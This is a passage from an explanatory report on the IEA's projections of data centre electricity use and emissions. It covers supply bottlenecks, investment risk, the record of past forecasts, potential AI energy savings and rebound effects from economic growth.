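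The IEA projects emissions of 350 million tonnes in 2035, which works out to 293 grams per kilowatt-hour for the 1,193 TWh in its Base Case. Today's figure is about 360 grams, so the projection depends on cleaner electricity. If carbon intensity stayed at 360 grams, emissions would reach about 430 million tonnes. At 293 grams, emissions would range from 276 million tonnes in the Headwinds Case to 480 million in the Lift-Off Case.

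### What limits growth

Developers cannot build data centres as fast as their plans suggest. The IEA reports these waiting times and shortages:

| Limit | IEA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to five to ten years in many places |
| Gas turbines | About five years for delivery |
| Transformers | Two to three years on average |
| Memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least late 2027 |

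The memory shortage limits how many servers can be built. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough high-speed memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. That output is broadly enough for the Base Case but leaves little room for faster growth. Because of these shortages, the IEA keeps its 2030 projection close to last year's despite a surge in planned projects.

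The IEA estimates that data centres will also need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. It expects the largest data centre companies to spend almost all the cash from their operations on capital investment in 2026, so they will increasingly have to borrow. A loss of investor confidence could then slow construction even if demand for AI kept growing.

That risk grew in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record. The chip companies in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. These falls make the Headwinds Case more likely, which assumes that difficulty earning money from AI reduces investment.

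Falling share prices do not justify a proportional cut in projected data centre electricity use. Existing data centres keep running when their owners' shares fall, and companies have already ordered much of the equipment for the next year or two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, share prices stalled across most of the AI industry, yet the large operators announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026. Even in the Headwinds Case, data centres use 72% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025.

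The main scenarios in the November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* are close to the previous year's, despite the energy crisis caused by the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Carbon Brief (Evans, 2026). The headline of Kitson's report on the *Outlook* gives a 70% rise in data centre emissions by 2030. This would take emissions from about 175 million tonnes to almost 300 million, which is consistent with reaching 350 million in 2035. The *Outlook* places more emphasis on the grid than before. According to 金融界, the IEA warns that data centre investment is pushing power grids towards their limits, with fewer than 100 projects together equal to Britain's peak demand.

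### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Tanner and colleagues recall outlying forecasts from about 2022 that AI would account for up to a fifth of the world's energy use in 2025. In 2025, AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and an even smaller share of its energy. According to Mytton, forecasters often go wrong by multiplying the energy of one query by the growth in users. This ignores both efficiency gains and the shift to tasks that need more energy, so the result can be too high or too low.

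The IEA's best-known forecasting error was partly the result of misquotation. In January 2024, *Electricity 2024* stated that data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. That figure included cryptocurrency mining and came from the top of a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh. Tanner and colleagues cite 1,050 TWh as one estimate for data centres, without mentioning mining or the rest of the range.

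A fair comparison has to include cryptocurrency mining. If data centres' electricity use grows by 14% to 17% in 2026, it will reach about 555 to 565 TWh. Adding the 150 to 200 TWh that Our World in Data estimates for mining gives roughly 700 to 770 TWh. That total is 4% to 12% below the central estimate and about 30% below the top of the range. Without mining, it would be nearly 50% below the top.

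Patterson and colleagues at Google have so far erred in the other direction, by being too optimistic. Their 2022 paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, argued that efficient models, chips and data centres, together with cleaner locations, could greatly reduce training emissions. Their forecast depended on wide adoption of these practices. They also noted that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years, but Google's total was growing, so a steady share still meant that machine learning used more energy.

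Developers used the efficiency gains to train much larger models. The Google team had earlier estimated that training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 1.3 GWh. Grok 4's final run took 310 GWh, about 240 times as much. Nobody publishes total training emissions for the industry, so a later plateau remains possible, but the largest runs show no sign of one.

The IEA's current method has a better record so far. Data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's April 2025 projection. One accurate year is weak evidence for a forecast to 2030 and even weaker evidence for one to 2035.

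### Energy savings from AI

AI can also reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by adjusting heating in buildings, finding waste in factories and planning better routes for lorries. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) in 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use today. In the Base Case, data centres would use 4.3 EJ that year (1 EJ is 278 TWh).

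The 13.5 EJ is a potential saving, not a forecast. The IEA took results from individual case studies and assumed that whole sectors adopt the same tools within ten years. The obstacles it lists include poor data, a shortage of digital skills and old equipment with no digital connection. Many electricity companies also earn a regulated return on physical equipment, which gives them less reason to choose software. About a third of the potential saving would have to be achieved to match the data centres' 4.3 EJ, and somewhat more if the comparison included the energy lost in generating electricity.

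Rebound effects could shrink the saving, since people use more heating or transport when it becomes cheaper, just as self-driving cars could lead to extra travel. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out applications that nobody has developed yet.

Companies also cannot easily use these savings to justify large language models. The IEA notes that many commercial energy-saving tools still use older AI methods, and that specialised models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general ones. Much of the 13.5 EJ could therefore be saved without most of the projected growth in data centres. Large models may help engineers write such tools or find better battery materials, but the estimate does not measure that contribution.

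### Extra energy use from economic growth

If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more to spend, and some of that spending will use energy. The IEA states in its summary that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The full report gives an increase of 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ, from a 1.3% to 3.8% rise in economic output. The summary's range is closer to the rise in output than to the rise in energy demand, so the full report's figures are safer to use.

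Energy demand grows about two thirds as much as output in this estimate. Most of the gains go to office-based services and to rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use. The estimate uses OECD economic modelling, which starts from experiments on how much AI speeds up particular tasks. The modelling assumes a particular rate of adoption and, in its central scenario, that AI keeps improving at its current pace.

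Both assumptions are open to dispute. The IEA cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.92% to 1.6% to output over ten years, and Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7%. Applying the same two-thirds ratio to 7% would raise energy demand by nearly 5%. Korinek and Suh describe a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the work people do) leads to growth of 18% a year. The IEA's energy estimate does not cover growth on that scale. Job losses, however, could reduce incomes and demand, and richer households might replace old cars and appliances with more efficient ones.

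The IEA warns against adding these figures together because their levels of certainty differ greatly. The sum would range from a decrease of about 3 EJ to an increase of about 10 EJ, based on 4.3 EJ for data centres, minus 13.5 EJ in savings, plus 6 to 19 EJ from extra economic growth. The IEA's scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook* include the data centres but neither the savings nor the extra growth.
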